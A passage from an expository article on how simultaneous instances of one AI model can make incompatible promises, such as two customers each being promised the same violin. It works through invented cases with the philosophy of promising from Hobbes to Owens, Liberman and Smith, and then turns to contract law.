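# Conflicting commitments made by simultaneous instances of one AI model

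## How separate instances of one model come to promise incompatible things

A company that uses an AI model can run many copies of it at once, each talking with a different person. Two copies can then make promises that can't both be kept, such as promising the same violin to two customers. This can happen without either copy lying or malfunctioning, simply because neither knows what the other has said. It raises old questions about who owes what to whom, which promise should take priority, and what the person who loses out can fairly ask for.

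### Models, instances and what each one knows

A *model* is a trained neural network, made up of its design and its weights, the numbers that training has fixed. An *instance* is that model at work on a single conversation or task. Its *context* is the information it has apart from the weights, which includes the instructions at the start, the conversation so far and any results from its tools. The *deployer* is the person or firm that puts the model to work, and its instances usually speak in the deployer's name. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes "operators", who build on the company's platform, from "users", who deal with the result. A shop with an AI assistant on its website is an operator, or deployer, and its customers are users.

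An instance is one model working through one conversation, wherever the computation runs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on how to count minds in language models, explain why an instance can't be identified with a particular computer. A single chip can process several conversations in parallel, and a single conversation can move between machines, with one step running in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California.

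A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. As it processes each token, it computes and stores pairs of vectors (lists of numbers): a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which carries the content. The trace of a promise is held in these stored pairs. At each later token, the model forms a query, compares it with the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. Beckmann and Butlin calculate how much information this involves for Llama 3 70B, which they estimate is at most a twentieth of the size of frontier systems. Its prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier text (8 attention heads, the parts that look up earlier text, in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

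An instance that has made a promise is connected to what it said in many ways, but only within that conversation. The weights, which every instance shares, do not change while the model talks, so the promise leaves a trace only in the conversation, which other instances cannot see. Between conversations, Beckmann and Butlin write, there is "no memory, no carried-over beliefs or intentions", and sharing a chip does not change that.

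A deployer can get around this by giving its instances a shared record, such as a booking system that each must check. But the record contains only what someone has entered. For example, a stock list that counts the violins on the shelf will still show one violin after an instance has promised it to a customer.

### What a promise is, and who can undo it

The philosopher David Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, assumes that people promise by communicating an intention to bind themselves with those very words. The one who makes the promise is the *promisor*, and the one who receives it is the *promisee*. Many moral duties, such as the duty not to harm people, are owed to everyone, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) notes that a promissory duty is owed only to the promisee. If the promisor breaks the promise, it is the promisee who has grounds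 for complaint and who can forgive. The promisee can also free the promisor from the duty beforehand, which is called *release*. This gives the promisee considerable control, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described as a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in that matter.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, apply these ideas to AI assistants that serve a whole team. They write a commitment as ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, meaning that the agent A owes the creditor y (their word for the promisee) the action α once the condition φ holds. Suppose an assistant tells a colleague (y) that it will book the Maple room for Friday (α) once the agenda is final (φ). Only the creditor, a person the creditor has named to decide, or a person the operator's policy allows to do so can release the assistant from the promise. If anyone else in the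 channel writes "don't book it", the promise still stands, even if that person outranks the creditor.

The part about policy fits a workplace, where a team may agree that a manager can cancel other people's requests. It would be odd for a shop to give itself the same power over its promises to customers. Hobbes raised this problem for promises to oneself, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. He argued that whoever can bind can also release, so a person with an obligation only to himself has no obligation at all. A shop that could release itself from its promises whenever it liked would be in much the same position.

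Wei and colleagues consider a single assistant in one channel, so A is clear. A becomes the hard entry to fill in when several instances are talking in several conversations.

### Four cases

Four invented cases bring out the different forms that the problem can take.

In VIOLIN, a music shop has one violin left and uses a model to answer its customers. At 10:00 one instance promises the violin to Alice. At 10:05 another instance, working in a separate context, promises it to Bilal. Owens argues that a promise should keep certain considerations out of the promisor's thinking. Someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend, for example, should not seriously weigh a more attractive invitation that comes later. Bilal's request is a bit like that later invitation, but the instance that receives it has no record of the promise to Alice, and so no reason to set the request aside. If Alice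 changes her mind at 10:10 and releases the first instance from its promise, the conflict disappears, but the instance talking with Bilal isn't told that it existed or ended.

NO ORDER is the same as VIOLIN, except that the two promises are made so close together, instead of five minutes apart, that nobody can tell from the machines' clocks which came first. Anyone who favoured Alice in VIOLIN because she came first will have to find another reason to favour one person here, or accept that there is none.

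In FRIDAY HOURS, a technician has 10 hours to give on Friday. Three instances each promise 4 of those hours to a different customer. Any two of the promises fit (8 hours) but all three do not (12), so someone who compared them pair by pair would find no conflict. Unlike a violin, the hours can also be divided. The technician could serve two customers in full and give the third 2 hours, or give each of them 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is less than any of them was promised.

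In OWN CONDUCT, one instance tells Chen, "I will never help anyone rebut your essay." Another instance of the same model promises Dana a rebuttal of that essay. Both promises concern only what the AI itself will do, not a deployer's goods or anything in short supply, so the meaning of "itself" matters much more here.

### Who has promised?

The promisees in these cases are easy to name, but the promisor could be the instance that spoke, the model behind it or the deployer whose assistant it is. If software cannot promise anything, as some people will object, then either the deployer has made the promise or Alice has only a misleading message. Some people who doubt that AIs have minds still face the problem of counting them. Beckmann and Butlin note that even a person who treats an AI's mental states as a useful fiction has to say which outputs belong to the same fictional mind.

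The instance is an obvious candidate for the promisor, since Alice was talking to it. Lehigh University's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the announcement of a lecture by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes the things people talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads" rather than abstract models or pieces of hardware. But such an entity is a rather weak promisor, because it never had a violin and may no longer be running when Alice comes to collect one. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AIs might understand their own identity, raises this worry about AI promises in general, because it is unclear how anyone could hold an AI to account for failing to follow through.

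Beckmann and Butlin describe a "model-persona view", on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour when a given persona, or stable character, is active. One "helpful assistant" would then be present on every server that runs the model. They compare this to the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer called Chanda is uploaded and his captors run several copies of him in parallel. The copies share his skills, temperament and values, and none is aware of the others. If viewers can accept that every copy is Chanda, perhaps they can also accept that a promise made by one copy is Chanda's promise.

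Beckmann and Butlin do not settle on this view, and they consider the objection that such a mind could hold contradictory beliefs, because two users might tell two instances incompatible news. They think this is less serious than it looks, because the instances are like branches from one starting point, and different beliefs on different branches are no stranger than a human's having different beliefs at different times. That reply seems harder to make for promises. Contradictory beliefs can stay on separate branches indefinitely, but Alice and Bilal will both turn up at the same counter. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper on how people recognise an AI's character, gives a more basic reason for doubt, namely that being able to switch the same disposition on repeatedly does not make all that activity one persisting subject.

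The deployer has neither problem. The shop still exists on Saturday, it owns the violin, and Alice can find it. But it may never have heard of either promise, and in OWN CONDUCT a deployer may have nothing to do with the matter.

Other writers are also unsure what counts as a single AI. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. They ask whether this is one agent, since the copies start out identical, or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. They treat this question separately from how to trace an AI's actions to a responsible human. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a proposal for how AI companies could make believable offers to their models, leaves open whether the individual receiving an offer is the weights, an instance with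 its prompt, or a larger system of many instances.

The choice changes the kind of conflict there is:

| Case | If each instance binds only itself | If the model is the promisor | If the deployer is the promisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIOLIN | One instance owes Alice the violin and another owes it to Bilal. Whichever delivers first blocks the other. | The model owes one violin to two people. | The shop owes one violin to two people. |
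| NO ORDER | As in VIOLIN, with no earlier promise to point to. | The model owes both, with no earlier promise to point to. | The shop owes both, with no earlier promise to point to. |
| FRIDAY HOURS | Three instances owe 4 hours each. Once two have delivered, the third finds 2 hours left. | The model owes 12 hours out of 10. | The firm owes 12 hours out of 10. |
| OWN CONDUCT | One instance owes Chen a refusal and another owes Dana a rebuttal. Both can keep their word, unless "I" covers other instances. | The model owes Chen a refusal and Dana a rebuttal, unless "I" covers only Chen's conversation. | The deployer owes both, if the instances were speaking for it at all. |

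When each instance binds only itself, no promisor in the table has incompatible duties. The two instances in VIOLIN are like two people who have each promised a friend the last free seat in a café. Each has one duty that it could fulfil, but they can't both succeed. When the promisor is the model or the deployer, a single party has made both promises. It must break one of them, and it cannot tell Bilal that someone else made the promise to Alice. These possibilities can also overlap, since a human shop assistant can promise something both personally and on the shop's behalf in the same sentence.

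### What "I" covers

OWN CONDUCT has a further difficulty, because the promise to Chen is about what "I" will never do. *The Artificial Self* lists six things that an AI's "I" could refer to: the weights, a character or persona, one conversation instance, a scaffolded system (the model with its tools, prompts and memory), a lineage of successive models, or the collective of all instances running at once.

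Some of these meanings of "I" settle Dana's case. If "I" means the conversation instance, Dana's instance did not make the promise and is free to write the rebuttal. If it means the weights or the collective, the rebuttal breaks the promise to Chen. If it means the lineage, the promise also binds next year's model. If it means a persona or a scaffolded system, the answer depends on details such as whether Dana used the same product as Chen or another firm's assistant that runs on the same weights under a different name and manner.

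The narrow reading makes "never" and "anyone" almost redundant. The instance ends with Chen's conversation, and normally only Chen will ever ask it for anything, so it would have promised Chen not to help Chen. Chen presumably understood the promise to cover more than that. The wide reading gives both words meaning, but it also means the instance made a promise on behalf of many other instances that it can neither see nor stop.

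It is easy to confuse who makes a promise with whose conduct the promise covers. An instance that binds only itself can still promise that no other instance will help, much as a clerk can promise that none of the other clerks will phone during dinner. If Dana then gets her rebuttal, Chen's instance has broken its promise even though Dana's instance has kept its own. The model itself could also make the promise but agree only to refuse within Chen's conversation. It would then have obligations to both people and could meet both.

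Asking the instance what it meant is unlikely to help much. According to *The Artificial Self*, AI systems rarely have a clear sense of which identity to adopt, and many follow cues from the user and the surrounding context. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists somewhat different candidate identities (weights, instance, family, goal and preference) and varies them in its experiments. Chen had some reason to take "I" in the wide sense, since the product has one name and its developer may intend one character behind it. Anthropic, for instance, hopes that Claude's "core identity remains the same" across interactions. But it also describes Claude as "losing memory at the end of a conversation", and a shared character doesn't give instances a shared memory. The shared character probably makes this sort of clash more likely, because the readiness to help that led one instance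 to make Chen a promise is also present in the conversation with Dana.

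## Philosophers on whether a second, conflicting promise binds

Suppose the shop is the promisor in VIOLIN, so that one party has promised the same violin to Alice at 10:00 and to Bilal at 10:05. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether the promise to Bilal binds. On one view, it does not, because the shop had nothing left to promise him. On another, it binds just as the promise to Alice does, and the shop will wrong one of them whatever it decides.

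### Hobbes's argument from giving a right away

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone in Bilal's position has no claim. In the chapter on promises, "Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts", he says that everyone starts with a natural right, the liberty to use their own power as they wish in order to stay alive. People can lay such rights aside either by renouncing them, without caring who benefits, or by transferring them to a particular person (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces this passage). Whoever has transferred a right has a duty not to hinder the new holder from enjoying it. Hobbes compares going back on the transfer to the absurdity of contradicting one's own opening position in a debate.

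Hobbes treats a promise as a transfer of this kind and concludes that "a former covenant makes void a later", because a man who has passed his right to one person today no longer has it to pass to someone else tomorrow. In VIOLIN, the shop may sell the violin to anyone before 10:00. At 10:00 it gives Alice the right to decide what happens to the violin. At 10:05 the shop no longer has that right, so what its instance says to Bilal transfers nothing. Owens notes that Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing about two decades after Hobbes, said the same.

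The argument doesn't depend on what anyone knew. A man who gives away his watch and forgets about it still can't give it away again. This makes Hobbes's rule convenient for separate instances, because the shop could compare two timestamps afterwards to settle which promise binds. In NO ORDER, however, nobody can tell which covenant came first, so Hobbes's argument gives no reason to prefer either customer.

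Hobbes's view also has an odd consequence if Alice changes her mind at 10:10 and releases the shop. The right to decide what happens to the violin goes back to the shop, but the promise to Bilal was void when the shop made it, and nothing has happened since to give it force. The shop could then sell the violin to a third customer without wronging Bilal, even though nobody else has a claim to it. It seems much more natural that the shop should now sell it to Bilal, because it promised to. A defender of Hobbes could add that void promises revive when the right returns, but that would mean the promise to Bilal was never entirely void.

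Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist who wrote before Hobbes, also compared promising to parting with property. He thought that a promise to give something is a step towards handing it over, while a promise to do something hands over part of one's liberty. (VIOLIN is a case of giving and OWN CONDUCT a case of doing.) But he set a looser limit than Hobbes, holding that no promise can oblige us to do what is "in itself unlawful", since nobody has the power to do such things. Owens suspects that "in itself" leaves room for conflicting promises. A cannibal feast is wrong in itself, but having lunch with a friend is not, even if one has promised to be somewhere else. Similarly, selling a violin to Bilal is wrong only because of the promise to Alice, so Grotius could accept that both promises bind.

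Hobbes's argument assumes that one party made both promises. If each instance binds only itself, the instance talking with Bilal hasn't already given away any right, so the promise to Alice can't void the promise to Bilal. Owens suggests in a footnote that a theory of this type might also prevent conflicts between different promisors by requiring a promisor to have a claim to do what it promises, as well as the freedom to do it. But an instance has no claim to the shop's violin, so both promises would fail by that standard.

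The rule looks less attractive in OWN CONDUCT. Suppose the model is the promisor and Chen's conversation came first. Under the rule, Chen then holds the model's right to help with rebuttals of the essay, so the promise to Dana is void. So is every later promise to help any other critic, even in conversations that Chen will never see. It is hard to believe that a single instance could take something away from everyone else who uses the model by saying one sentence to one user.

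### Owens's case that both promises bind

Owens separates Hobbes's claim that conflicting promises can't both bind from his claim that the earlier promise is the binding one. He tests both claims against three marks of an obligation. First, it makes sense for people to do something simply because they think they are obliged to, even if they see nothing else in its favour. Second, an obligation excludes some considerations from their thinking, as a promised holiday excludes the attractions of a later invitation. Third, if they breach the obligation, guilt and blame are normally fitting, and the promisee has something to forgive.

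It is not among these marks that one ought, all things considered, to do what one is obliged to do. Owens follows H. L. A. Hart in thinking that a person can owe someone an act and still ought not to do it, for instance because keeping the promise would cause great suffering. This matters because there is a well-known proof that conflicting "oughts" are impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets it out in symbols. Write O(A) for "the shop ought to give Alice the violin", O(B) for "the shop ought to give Bilal the violin", and C for "the shop can". The proof then runs:

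1. O(A)
2. O(B)
3. Not C(A and B), because there is only one violin.
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
5. If O(A and B), then C(A and B), because "ought" implies "can".

Lines 1, 2 and 4 imply O(A and B), while lines 3 and 5 imply its denial. Anyone who wants to keep the first three lines has to give up line 4 or line 5. A related proof uses neither line 4 nor line 5. Giving Bilal the violin means not giving it to Alice, so if the shop ought to give it to Bilal, it ought not to give it to Alice. Since the shop also ought to give it to Alice, the proof concludes that giving her the violin is both required and forbidden.

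Owens can accept all this, because he is talking about obligations. Judith Jarvis Thomson likewise holds that obligations can conflict but "oughts" can't. The shop ought to do one thing on the day, and it still has an obligation to each customer. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) also points out that having to violate one obligation or another is not enough for a genuine dilemma, in which every option would actually be wrong. So one can agree with Owens about promises without believing in genuine dilemmas.

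Owens argues that Hobbes can't treat the earlier of two conflicting promises as the only binding one. Suppose I promise to have lunch with you, and later promise to help John move house at the time of our lunch. John can't move without me, so I ought to help him, even though I promised you first. Hobbes thinks that people ought to do what they are obliged to do, so if only the lunch promise were binding, I ought to have lunch with you instead.

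Hobbes might instead say that the promise to John has cancelled the promise about lunch. Owens replies that all three marks of an obligation to have lunch remain. Going to lunch because I promised would be weak of me, but it would make sense. In choosing between the two promises, I should ignore my own convenience. When I let you down, it is fitting to feel guilty and ask for your forgiveness.

This case is less decisive against Hobbes than it might look, because John's need for help is so great that it might justify missing lunch even if I had promised him nothing. My promise to him could then be void after all. But suppose I go to lunch and leave John standing beside his boxes. He can surely complain that I promised, as well as that he needed me, and Hobbes's theory doesn't allow the first complaint.

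In Owens's other main case, you have too little of a lifesaving drug for everyone and have promised it to nobody. You will feel awful about those who die, but if you chose rightly you have not wronged them, so you might ask for their understanding but not their forgiveness. Suppose instead that you had promised the drug to one group and then discover a larger group that it could save. Even if you should save the larger group, Owens thinks that your distress will be of a different kind, because you are letting down people to whom you gave your word and would much prefer never to have given it. You would also feel differently if a natural event had made it impossible to keep your promise, say by destroying the drug before you could deliver it. Owens takes this to show that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't cancel the promise, though a physical obstacle might.

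The case sets a promise against a duty to rescue. Owens extends it to pairs of promises, saying that someone who stands up one person to keep a promise to another should have a milder form of the same feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses critics of this style of argument, who reply that such feelings prove little. A person can feel intense regret without having done wrong, as when an army medic has to amputate a leg with too little anaesthetic. Insisting that the feeling is guilt assumes that the person did wrong, which is the point in dispute. People can also feel guilt when they did nothing wrong. The encyclopedia describes Bill, a careful driver who kills a boy whose sled skids under his car. Bill isn't at fault, but we would think it strange if he felt he had nothing to apologise for.

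Bill's case is a weaker objection to Owens than it may seem, because Owens compares two situations that both end in deaths and asks what the promise adds. The objection that he assumes his conclusion is harder to answer. Guilt is also hard to use as a test when the promisor is a shop or a piece of software.

Another of Owens's arguments relies less on feelings. He uses it for promises to do wrong, but it also applies to Bilal's case. If the shop has decided to give Alice the violin, and Bilal rings beforehand to say he no longer wants it, the shop's moral position improves, because it was about to let him down and now it won't. If the promise to Bilal had not been binding, he would have had nothing to release the shop from.

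### Thomson, Shiffrin and Reinach

Thomson agrees with Owens that a promise can bind even if keeping it would wrong someone else. In one example, a person promises to lend a book and then discovers that it belongs to a third party. She holds that the promise binds, even though the person could keep it only by stealing the book. She says a promise to take part in a terrorist plot does not bind, because the promisee was at fault for accepting it. By her test, the promise to Bilal binds, because he had never heard of Alice and so was not at fault for accepting it.

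The case might be different if the instance had told Bilal about Alice and he had asked for the violin anyway. He would then have accepted a promise that he knew the shop could keep only by wronging her. Owens thinks that even this promise would bind. He imagines someone who badly needs a book that its owner has already promised to a more charming borrower. The person who needs the book can still ask for it, and treat the resulting conflict as the owner's responsibility.

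Seana Shiffrin rejects Hobbes's conclusion but does not go as far as Owens. She thinks conflicting promises are sometimes valid, and denies that anyone who treats promises as transfers of rights must accept Hobbes's view of conflicting ones. But she holds that a promise to do something immoral in itself never binds, and that the person who makes one instead commits a wrong of misrepresentation, by claiming to take on an obligation that nobody could take on.

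A Hobbesian might apply that idea to Bilal and say that the shop misled him about what it could promise. But that wrong would be complete at 10:05, before the shop had failed to deliver anything, and it would remain even if Alice dropped out and Bilal got his violin.

The philosopher furthest from Hobbes is Adolf Reinach, a German phenomenologist of the early twentieth century. *The Promise of the Impossible* explains that he thought the order in which obligations arise does not affect how strongly they bind, so a promise made yesterday binds as strongly as one made fifteen years ago. If he is right, being first gives Alice no advantage.

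Owens is less strict, and says that having agreed to the lunch first "doubtless counts for something". The two promises in VIOLIN are otherwise alike, so their order could be enough to break the tie and settle who gets the violin, though the promise to Bilal would not disappear. NO ORDER lacks even this tie-breaker, and the best the shop can do is keep one promise or the other. Some philosophers who deny that there are moral dilemmas say the same about symmetrical cases in general. On their view, a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning people ought to save one or the other, and does no wrong whichever she picks.

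### Does a conflict need an earlier fault?

In the lunch case I have probably done something wrong already, by forgetting the lunch or by ignoring it when John asked for help. Philippa Foot and Thomson hold that a conflict of this kind always results from some such fault. Owens illustrates their position with a person who has knowingly borrowed more than he can repay. He will wrong whichever lender goes unpaid, but only because he shouldn't have borrowed so much. On their view, a fully conscientious person would never be in this situation.

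Owens denies this, and the drug case supports him, since the promisor had no way of knowing about the larger group. But in that case a promise conflicts with a duty to rescue. He would need a different case to show that two promises can conflict without anyone being at fault.

VIOLIN looks like a conflict that arose through no fault of the promisor, because neither instance forgot or ignored anything. Whether it is one depends on who the promisor is. If each instance binds only itself, no single party has two obligations, and Foot and Thomson have nothing to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a multi-person dilemma. If the shop is the promisor, it has two obligations, but Foot and Thomson can attribute the conflict to the shop's choice to run its instances without a shared record.

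The case counts against them only if the shop itself made the promises and was not to blame for the conflict. Suppose the shop had kept a reliable record of its promises, but a freak network failure hid the entry about Alice for five minutes. Then it has made two binding promises without significant fault, and Owens seems right.

If the model is the promisor, it is harder to find anyone to blame. Some philosophers hold that a collective can have obligations only if there is, or should be, a central standpoint from which it makes decisions. A shop has one in its owner or manager. The instances of a model, taken together, may have none, since no part of the model was in a position to compare the two promises. (Whether a group can hold consistent commitments at all is a further problem.)

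An agent's own conduct can also create a stranger kind of conflict. Suppose that the promise to Chen binds the model as a whole, while the promise to Dana binds only the instance that made it. Alexander Dietz has described a similar case among humans, in which a small group is obligated to save two strangers and can do so only if every member helps, but one member is obligated to save her own child at the same time. As the encyclopedia notes, one of these agents is part of the other. The instance that made the promise to Dana is in the parent's position, but it is less likely to notice the conflict because it doesn't know that the model has promised anything to Chen.

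Ruth Barcan Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. "Keep your promises" meets this test because there is a possible world in which the shop has two violins and can keep both promises, though a shop with only one must still break a promise. Marcus also argued that people have a duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise. A person can do this by keeping a diary, but an instance sees only its own conversation and can do very little. The duty therefore falls mostly on the deployer, who decides whether instances share a record and whether they may make promises at all.

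### When it is permissible to promise

A promise can bind even though the promisor shouldn't have made it. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Alida Liberman gives four conditions for making a promise permissibly. The promised act and the means to it must be permissible, the promise must not deceive, the promisor must be firmly committed to keeping it, and she must have a realistic view of what she can do.

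Liberman writes mainly about politicians' campaign promises, but one of her smaller examples is closer to VIOLIN. A farmer, MacDonald, promises his farm to his daughter, knowing that the government may seize the land for a highway. He can still promise in good faith if she knows about the risk. In another version, his friends jeer at the idea of a woman running a farm, and he suspects that he will give in to them. Liberman thinks that he shouldn't promise in that case, because his doubt is about his own resolve. Either he isn't committed enough or he is being unrealistic about himself.

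For the instance talking with Bilal, other instances' promises are like the highway, because it doesn't control them. It may promise him the violin if he knows about the risk, but in VIOLIN it didn't warn him, though perhaps it could have. Even if an instance can't know about Alice, it can know in general that it is one of many and that a stock list doesn't show promises. But whether it would think to say so depends a good deal on what the deployer has told it about the shop's systems.

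The shop is in a different position, because the promises that might stop it from delivering are its own. Liberman requires a promisor to believe blamelessly that she will be able to deliver. A shop can hardly believe that blamelessly if it lets many instances promise when it has only one item in stock and keeps no record of their promises. This differs from weakness of will, which is Liberman's main concern when she discusses inner doubts. Most of the fault in VIOLIN therefore seems to lie with the shop, though an instance that promised flatly when it could have hedged may share a little of it.

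In OWN CONDUCT, the instance bears more of the fault. If "I will never help anyone rebut your essay" covers the whole model, the instance has promised something it cannot bring about, and so lacks a realistic view of itself. If it covers only Chen's conversation, the promise is easy to keep but will probably leave Chen with a false belief. Either way, the promise fails one of Liberman's conditions. The instance could have seen this without knowing anything about Dana, as long as it had a rough idea of what it is. Its developer shares the responsibility if it could have trained the model not to speak this way. A deployer that never expected its assistant to make promises about essays is less responsible.

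An instance could avoid some of these problems by making its promise conditional, telling Bilal that the violin is his provided that the shop hasn't already promised it to someone else. That would be honest, but Liberman notes that when the condition fails there is no obligation, and so no duty to apologise or make amends. A shop that attached such a condition to every promise would protect itself but leave its customers little to rely on.

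### Using one promise to escape another

A promisor may also make a conflicting promise on purpose. In *A Paradox of Promising*, Smith (1997) notes that a promise can turn an act that would have been wrong into a duty. Henry Sidgwick worried that people could then evade any obligation just by promising not to fulfil it. Smith's example is a university dean, Baker, who has money for one temporary lecturer. If the money goes to Classics, a fair search will hire her cousin. Other departments need it more, so giving it to Classics would be wrong. Baker wants her cousin to have a job, so she promises Classics the money and now appears to have a duty to provide it.

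Smith argues that we should judge making a promise and then keeping or breaking it as one sequence of acts, and she gives the acts numbers. Funding Classics is worth 2 and funding another department is worth 8. Making a promise is worth nothing in itself, and breaking one costs 10. Everything then depends on whether keeping a promise earns anything:

| What Baker does | If keeping a promise adds 10 | If keeping a promise adds nothing |
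|---|---|---|
| Promises, then funds Classics | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 |
| Promises, then funds another department | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Doesn't promise, funds Classics | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't promise, funds another department | 8 | 8 |

If keeping a promise had value of its own, morality would require Baker to make her self-serving promise, which is absurd. Smith concludes that breaking a promise is bad but keeping one adds nothing. She gives the example of a lifeguard trying to save a drowning child. If the lifeguard does everything she can, her effort is no better for her having also promised the child's mother to try, but if she gives up early, the promise makes her failure worse.

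Smith's numbers can be adapted to a shop that promises Bilal the violin in order to get out of its promise to Alice. Suppose selling to Alice is worth 5 and selling to Bilal is worth 8, before subtracting 10 for breaking a promise. If the shop has promised only Alice, selling to her scores 5 and selling to Bilal scores 8 − 10 = −2. Once it has also promised Bilal, selling to Alice scores 5 − 10 = −5, while selling to Bilal still scores −2.

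So the trick works, in that the shop should now sell to Bilal. But the shop was wrong to promise him anything, because its best course at the outset was to make no further promise and sell to Alice. Smith accepts results like this because doing wrong often changes what one has to do next. She also considers a stricter rule, on which a wrongful promise like this matters only if someone has relied on it. Under that rule, the shop should still sell to Alice if Bilal has not yet relied on the promise.

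The instance in VIOLIN wasn't trying to escape from anything. It fits Smith's description of someone who promises in good faith, without knowing the facts that make the promise a bad one. According to Smith, such a person has done what is objectively wrong but subjectively right, and deserves no blame. This excuse applies better to the instance than to the shop. A shop that would rather sell to the later customer at a higher price can benefit from instances that can't see one another's promises, because each instance can innocently make a promise that the shop could not make innocently.

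Chen's promise, like Baker's, may also be suboptimal. *Promising to Do Wrong*, a later paper on Smith's puzzle, distinguishes suboptimal promises from wicked ones, such as promises to kill or steal. Refusing to help with a rebuttal isn't wicked, but an AI that helps people answer arguments is usually doing something more useful than one that refuses. If that is true here, the instance shouldn't have made the promise to Chen. On Smith's main view, there would still be a moral reason not to break it. On her stricter rule, there would be such a reason only if Chen had relied on the promise, perhaps by publishing an essay that Chen would otherwise have held back.

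### What the disappointed promisee can claim

Nearly everyone can agree that the shop should explain itself to the customer who loses out. W. D. Ross thought that a promise creates only a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless a stronger moral consideration outweighs it. He still said that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the promisee somehow. Simon Blackburn gives an example with no conflict of duties, in which a coach rightly picks one player for the team but still encourages the player who missed out, as a matter of basic decency. So even a follower of Hobbes can think that the shop should ring Bilal. Philosophers disagree about whether he has a claim to anything more.

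Owens thinks the shop has wronged Bilal even if it was justified in letting him down. In that case Bilal shouldn't blame the shop, but it still has reason to ask for his forgiveness. If the conflict was the shop's own fault, it is more like the borrower, who is to blame whichever lender he fails to repay. A careless shop therefore owes Bilal an admission that it was careless, as well as regret about the violin.

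The table is based on the assumptions that the shop is the promisor in VIOLIN, that the model is the promisor in OWN CONDUCT, and that the promise to Chen came first and covers every instance.

| View | If Alice gets the violin, what does the shop owe Bilal? | If Dana gets her rebuttal, what does the model owe Chen? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes and Pufendorf | Nothing under the promise, which was void. | Chen holds the only valid promise, so helping Dana is an injustice to Chen. |
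| Ross | Some way of making it up to him, although the shop did no wrong if Alice's claim was stronger. | The same, if Dana's claim was stronger. |
| Thomson | He keeps a claim against the shop, even if it was permissible to let him down. | Chen keeps a claim in the same way. |
| Owens | An explanation, something to make up for the loss, and a request for forgiveness. | The same, so far as a model can give them. |
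| Liberman | The violin, unless a weightier duty excused the breach. Nothing, if the promise was conditional and the condition failed. | The promised refusal, unless a weightier duty excused the breach. |

These views offer little guidance on what would count as making it up to someone. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, offer a way to work it out. They argue that every valid promise has a point, which is the reason the promisor communicates for doing the promised thing for the promisee's sake. The point determines how strong the obligation is. A promise to look after someone's horse binds more strongly than a promise to look after her thyme, and a violinist's promise to her neighbour not to play on Sundays weakens as the neighbour goes deaf. If the conversation with Bilal was about an audition on Monday, and the one with Alice was about something to hang on a wall, the shop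 has a stronger obligation to Bilal, even though Alice came first.

The point of a promise also determines what else would satisfy it. Riedener and Schwind imagine a woman who promises to wear her red jacket so that a friend can find her in a crowd. She may wear an equally bright yellow coat instead, if she tells him in time. Similarly, the shop might keep its word to Bilal by finding him another violin that is at least as good for his purposes, so that no one loses out. Even a generous voucher would not satisfy the promise, because it offers a different kind of benefit and Bilal could reasonably prefer the violin.

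If the shop can't find another violin in time, what it still owes Bilal depends on whether his reason for wanting one still applies. Riedener and Schwind compare two broken promises. Someone who promised a partner to be faithful, and ruined the relationship with a long affair, owes an apology and perhaps reparation, but doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate. A father who promised his children not to smoke, and then had a few cigarettes at a party, still owes it to them not to smoke afterwards. If Bilal needed the violin for Monday's audition, one on Tuesday is no use to him, and the shop can only apologise and compensate him for what he lost. If he wanted to learn to play, the shop should offer him the next one.

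The promise to Chen is more like the promise about smoking. A single rebuttal doesn't remove Chen's reason for wanting the AI to stay out of the argument. If the promise binds the whole model, then after helping Dana it owes Chen an apology and should refuse the next person who asks, but the instance that gets that request will have no information about the promise to Chen or the help given to Dana.

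## Legal rules that rank rival claims by time, and their alternatives

Philosophers disagree about whether the promise to Bilal binds, but contract law has a fairly settled answer. If the shop has agreed to sell one violin to both Alice and Bilal, both contracts bind it, and the earlier one does not override the later one just because it came first. Timing matters more to who ends up owning the violin, but ownership often depends on who first collected it, registered it or gave notice of a claim, rather than who was first promised it.

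### Contracts and ownership

A contract gives Alice a personal claim, which she can enforce against the shop but generally not against strangers, while a property right holds against everyone. If Alice has only a contract and Bilal has taken the violin home, her claim is against the shop. If she already owned the violin, she may be able to demand it from Bilal. A shop can owe the same violin to twenty people even though only one of them can be its sole owner.

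Some promises are not contracts. In the English case *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), Dodds offered to sell Dickinson a property for £800 and promised to keep the offer open until nine o'clock on Friday. On Thursday he sold it to someone else. The Court of Appeal held that Dodds was free to sell because Dickinson had given nothing in return for the promise to wait. If an instance merely tells Alice that the shop will hold the violin while she thinks about it, she may have no claim in English law, even if she has a moral one. German law protects her better, since an offer there normally binds its maker for a reasonable time. The rest of this section assumes that both customers have agreed to buy at a fixed price and that the shop is bound by what its instances agreed.

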